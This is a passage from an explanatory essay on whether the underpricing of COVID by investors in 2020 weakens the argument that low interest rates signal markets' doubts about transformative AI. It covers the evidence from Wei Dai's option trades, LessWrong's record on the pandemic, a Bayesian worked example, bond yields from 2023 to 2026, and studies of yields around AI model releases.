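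This is much better evidence of skill than the puts alone, but it isn't the record Meadows asked for. Dai calls the figures a very rough estimate, because the trades were spread over many accounts and mixed with income, spending and taxes. High returns may also reflect high risk, and Dai sometimes invested borrowed money on top of a full position in the market. When a reader asked for standard measures of risk, Dai looked into it and found more than 1,000 monthly statements. In a sample pair, one account had lost 20% in a month, and neither Dai nor two AI models could work out why. Dai concedes that luck is hard to rule out without the trading log, but still regards the COVID result as strong evidence against the EMH.

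Some people who profited may also have kept quiet. Dai believes that at least a couple of others around LessWrong may have done about as well and prefer not to discuss it.

The later profits came mostly from shares and options, often in companies so small that Dai's own orders eventually moved the price. In late 2020, for instance, Dai wrote about shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Their shareholders could ask for their money back before a merger, which limited the loss, and three that Dai had picked rose 70 to 200% in two months. Another example was a pair of securities that were supposed to pay the same dividends but traded at different prices. A professional whom Dai consulted through a friend warned that the price gap could last a long time while Dai paid to borrow the shares.

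Mistakes like these can persist because they are too small for large funds to bother with, so they are weak evidence about the S&P 500, where a fund could have bought puts on a huge scale. Dai also avoided trading bonds altogether.

### Did LessWrong see the pandemic early?

Luck would be a less convincing explanation if a whole community had foreseen the crash. LessWrong's public record gives little support to the members who have sometimes congratulated the forum on being early. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* counts six posts about the virus up to 20 February, including one on washing hands. It finds that posting jumped only after 27 February and concludes that the forum was about a week behind the stock market. The delay was about three days if measured from 24 February, when the steep falls began.

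A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later compared the posts with official warnings and called the claim of foresight a complete myth. On 25 February, the US Centers for Disease Control warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and San Francisco declared an emergency. The next day, Canada's health minister advised people to store food and medicine. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February. In a late-January poll, 37% of Americans already said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the US.

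Defenders answer that counting posts misses what people did. One member prepared early and warned a friend but published nothing, assuming others could reach the same conclusion. A member in Berlin used the virus at a meetup on 16 February as an example of something worth preparing for. An emergency department worker in Australia found that the forum was two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers. A few people elsewhere in the same circles also raised the alarm publicly, including in a blog post on 30 January and a podcast on 3 February. Econlib reproduces a tweet by Yudkowsky from 17 February, followed by a chart of the S&P 500 after that date.

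These examples show that some members acted before most of the public, but not that the community as a whole did. The post's author found it hard to see why posting would have jumped so suddenly if most members had been preparing for weeks. The poll is not a fair comparison, since people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. Many Americans were worried in January, and stocks still rose to a record.

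The early warnings were also more cautious than people tend to remember. A late-January post that commenters singled out as the clearest alarm put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at above 2%. A reader of *Open & Welcome Thread* first said 10% and then 5%. Estimates like these fit the record stock price better than they fit such cheap options. A put that pays 25 times its cost in a crash is worth buying if the chance of a crash is above 4%, so Dai could have been right to buy while thinking a loss was likely.

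## Does the COVID case weaken the argument from interest rates?

The COVID case weakens the argument from interest rates only slightly. Investors underpriced a publicly known danger for several weeks in early 2020, so they could also be neglecting transformative AI. But the critics' best reasons for believing this have little to do with the pandemic.

### Were bond investors thinking about AI?

A week after Chow and colleagues published their essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that bond prices contained no forecast of transformative AI, because hardly anyone who traded bonds had made one. Nearly all the world's money helps set interest rates, and very little of it belongs to people betting on AI. Those few people also had better trades, such as buying shares in companies that would profit from AI. Mowshowitz estimated that the essay's bond trade would return only about 10% even under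 favourable assumptions.

His argument mentions COVID in one line, which gives the date of the stock market's peak. The COVID case shows that investors can neglect something big, but not that they were neglecting AI.

The reader who wrote the top comment beneath the essay called market prices "aggregations of traders' cognition" and expected trading firms' internal messages to contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates. Mowshowitz thought this slightly too strong, because a few traders, himself included, had taken AI into account. In 2021 he took out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5%, mostly for reasons other than AI, and by January 2023 he had made more from it than from all his other income since taking it out.

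Trevor Chow, who co-wrote the essay, replied under the username tmychow that many people in finance were thinking about AI. He also argued that the objection would apply to any claim of mispricing, since anyone who thinks an asset is mispriced believes that other traders haven't followed the same reasoning. Critics, he said, therefore have to explain why AI is different from any other trade.

Another reader took a middle position, arguing that some investors probably had a rough probability for transformative AI within five or ten years, since the investment firm SoftBank had justified its spending on technology companies with a similar idea. But the reader thought hardly anyone was trying to forecast 30 years ahead. If that is right, the low rates of 2022 were reasonable evidence against transformative AI by 2032 but poor evidence about the 2040s.

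### Which of Yudkowsky's objections depend on COVID?

In a comment on the same essay, Yudkowsky objected that investors had been oblivious to COVID and that even someone who foresaw the pandemic could not have predicted real interest rates. He also objected that a bet on human extinction never pays out.

The charge that markets are oblivious rests mostly on COVID, though Yudkowsky also pointed to the financial crisis of 2008. A few traders saw that crisis coming and made fortunes, but they didn't have enough money to shift the whole market. The 2008 crisis resembles AI more closely than COVID does in one way, because the market's mistake lasted for years.

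Yudkowsky suggested an exercise to show how hard it is to predict real rates. Readers imagine knowing about the pandemic before everyone else, decide what real rates will do, choose a trade in a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked bonds, and then look up what happened. Real yields fell, jumped in March and then fell again. Yudkowsky didn't think anybody had predicted the sequence of a crash, a steeper recovery after the Federal Reserve stepped in, and high inflation later. A trader could predict only that people would soon notice the virus and pay more for options, which is how Wei Dai made money.

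If real rates are as hard to predict as the COVID example suggests, low rates are a poor guide to what investors expect, but COVID is also weak evidence that the bond market made a mistake. Option prices were the most clearly wrong in February 2020, but Chow and colleagues rely on bonds.

The objection also matters less for very short timelines. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate. By comparison, five-year real yields rose by about one point during the panic of March 2020. If the model is even roughly right, a change that large would be hard to mistake for ordinary noise.

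The argument about extinction doesn't depend on COVID. Traders normally correct a wrong price because they get paid when other people eventually agree that it was wrong. In a pandemic, this happens when the cases appear. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to agree or to be paid, and a trader who wrongly bets on extinction would, according to Yudkowsky, be embarrassed and fired. Even a trader who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 could profit only if many others became convinced well before then.

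A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same argument with an imaginary machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The money would be useless by then, because the machine's owner would be either dead or already rich, so nobody would want to own the machine on the last day. Nobody would therefore pay for it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. The author concluded that interest rates would rise only if something like tens of millions of people decided to save less.

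Chow and colleagues had conceded that extinction might come before prices adjusted, but only if AI became overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight (a scenario known as "foom") and markets were poor at anticipating it. With slower progress, other investors would have time to change their minds. Borrowing to spend now also doesn't depend on anyone else being convinced. But each person can borrow only so much, so a few well-informed borrowers would hardly affect the world's interest rates.

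Some investors who expect transformative AI soon do bet on it. One reply to the Forum post described many who held shares in AI companies because the returns were better than on interest-rate bets, and because they thought ownership might still matter after transformative AI arrived. The missing payoff is therefore a good reason to ignore bond prices when estimating the risk of sudden extinction, but a weaker one when estimating the chance of a boom that investors survive.

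### How similar are the two cases?

| | COVID in February 2020 | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before prices correct | Two weeks after Dai's first purchase | Possibly years or decades |
| When people agree that it is happening | Within weeks, as cases appear | Possibly not until it arrives |
| What the trader bets on | Options on the S&P 500 | Long-term government bonds |
| What a correct bet pays | Ten times the stake for Dai | About 20% for each point that rates rise |

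Borrowing can increase the return on the bond trade. Chow and colleagues estimated that a fund designed to triple such a bet would gain 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. That is still far less than Dai made, and the wait would be much longer.

The wait matters because of limits to arbitrage, the costs, risks and delays that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, Halperin said that these limits are worse for trades that take a long time to pay off. He gave the example of US presidential elections, where betting odds four years ahead can imply a surprisingly high probability of winning for people who have no chance, because anyone who bets against them has to tie up money for four years.

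By this reasoning, a mistake about AI could last much longer than the mistake about COVID. But the reasoning is weaker when the predicted date is closer. Halperin said that market prices made him less worried about scenarios in which AI transforms the world by 2027, since markets are probably better at forecasting over short periods.

Stock prices corrected within weeks of the first warnings about COVID. Defenders of markets can say that a delay of a few weeks hardly matters for a technology that may be decades away. Critics can answer that investors reacted only once the virus was spreading visibly in several countries, and that there may be no equivalent sign for AI until very late. The critics' point is more relevant to extinction than to an economic boom, which would probably become visible in stages, through company profits, investment and growth.

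### How much should one failure count?

Defenders of the essay pointed to unclaimed profits, and also argued that people who bet against markets nearly always lose. One argued for a strong presumption against massive market errors on any "randomly selected proposition". COVID entered the debate because investors seemed to have got it wrong, so it was not randomly selected. Another defender doubted that the markets' slow response was much of a failure, recalling a forecasting tournament in mid-January 2020 in which only one participant gave COVID more than a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people.

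A made-up example shows how much depends on whether investors would notice. Suppose you start with a 30% belief that transformative AI is coming soon. If it isn't coming soon, low interest rates are 95% likely. If it is, and investors are paying attention, low rates are only 10% likely. You then observe low rates:

0.3 × 0.10 ÷ (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

Your belief that transformative AI is coming soon falls from 30% to about 4%. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that investors would miss transformative AI if it were coming, and that rates would certainly stay low if they missed it. The probability of low rates if AI is coming soon is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 73%, and your belief falls only to about 25%.

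| Chance that investors miss it | Chance of low rates if AI is coming soon | Belief after seeing low rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 8% |
| 20% | 28% | 11% |
| 33% | 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 73% | 25% |

COVID alone can't move anyone from the top of this table to the bottom. If you thought investors had missed one of 20 comparable events, adding COVID makes it two of 21, or about 10%, and your final belief rises from 6% to 8%. If instead you thought only five past events were strange enough to be comparable, and investors had missed one of them, adding COVID makes it two of six, and your final belief rises from 11% to 15%.

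Reaching 70% requires reasons specific to AI, such as the long wait or the missing payoff. A faulty formula, which is the joint hypothesis problem again, would also get you to 70%.

Halperin only partly answered the COVID objection in the podcast interview. The host mentioned people who had made large profits from the pandemic and asked whether others might know something about AI that markets had missed. Halperin said this was possible but warned of the selection effect in such anecdotes. His own first investment, as a teenager, was a few hundred dollars in the chipmaker TSMC, which he sold in the week the market hit bottom in the financial crisis. He added that people who work hard to gather information should expect some reward for it.

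These are good explanations of why a few people beat the market. But they don't explain why options on the whole S&P 500 were still cheap on 19 February 2020, after weeks of public warnings.

### Did investors react late to AI after 2023?

Mowshowitz expected investors to be slow at every step, and said he would be very surprised if they had priced in a large enough effect from AI by the end of 2023 or even 2024. This forecast is hard to score because "enough" depends on how powerful AI turns out to be.

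AI share prices fit the comparison with COVID well. Nvidia rose by roughly 1,000% between the essay's publication in January 2023 and the podcast. Investors had clearly not expected such demand for AI chips. But a share price can also rise that much through a run of good news that nobody could have foreseen. Mowshowitz recommended AI companies as a group before the rise, which makes this better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Still, as with the COVID puts, everyone who bought AI shares in 2023 was making much the same bet, so their gains amount to little more than one correct prediction.

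Real interest rates also rose, but much less. The 30-year US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok 2026) reports that it reached 3.02% on 20 August. The ten-year rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange 2026) reports that it was 2.95% in early December 2026.

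In Chow and colleagues' model, a 1.4-point rise in rates is slightly more than a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would cause. It would have cut the price of a bond fund with a 20-year duration by about 28%. Someone betting against the fund would have earned less than that, because short sellers have to pay the interest and inflation compensation on the bonds. Rates moved in the direction of the bet, but AI shares returned far more, as Mowshowitz had expected.

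Investors' hopes for AI are probably not the main reason for the rise in interest rates. Halperin attributed it mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, and said 2.75% was far below what rates would be if investors shared the expectations for AI common in San Francisco. He thought AI companies were probably pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) also links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. AI can therefore raise interest rates even if no lender expects explosive growth.

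The sell-off in AI shares in November 2026 is a small test of whether hopes for AI had been holding real rates up. If they had, rates should have fallen when investors lost confidence. Instead, real yields appear to have risen as worries about growth increased. A global index of inflation-linked bonds lost 1.91% that month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43%, according to *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 金融界. The article points to cheaper oil and central banks' readiness to tighten policy. One month is weak evidence, but it fits Halperin's explanation better than one based on AI.

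By 2025 it was also harder to argue that investors hadn't thought about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin had inspired the original essay, was running a fund of about $1.5 billion based on the idea that transformative AI was near. He expected rates to rise once bond traders recognized this. Yet Halperin reported that banks and consultancies had, on average, barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts. Many of them had presumably heard the argument by then, so they seem more likely to have disagreed with it than overlooked it.

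In February 2026, stocks fell after an essay by Citrini spread online, and some people blamed the essay. It was written as if from June 2028 and described mass layoffs of office workers and a collapse in consumer spending. Halperin saw the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if an essay with little new information did move prices, that also supports the top comment from 2023, because investors who had already thought the scenario through would have had little reason to sell.

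### What happened to bond yields when new models came out?

Andrews and Farboodi looked for more direct evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

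They also checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI around each release. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where forecasters did so. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's view that the bond market ignores AI, and the authors conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously. But the equation r = ρ + σg predicts that yields would rise.

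The statistical evidence is moderate. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the main method gives a 4% probability that chance alone would produce movements this large within 15 trading days of a release, and a 13% probability within 30 trading days.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the sample to 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so there was almost no overall effect. Björkegren also found that the change in yields did not differ meaningfully between cases where Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier and cases where they moved them later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two studies use different models and periods, and neither has much data.

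If the fall around closed releases is real, lower expectations for growth may not be the cause. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay about research with Howard Kung and James Paron, offers another explanation, which is that faster productivity growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. In either case, bond investors could be well informed and optimistic about AI while long-term rates stayed low.

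Halperin doesn't treat market prices as conclusive either. In the podcast he said prices had been most useful before ChatGPT, when few people were studying AI timelines. He also said he considered transformative AI substantially more likely than market prices implied, and that he now spent at least half his working time on the economics of AI.
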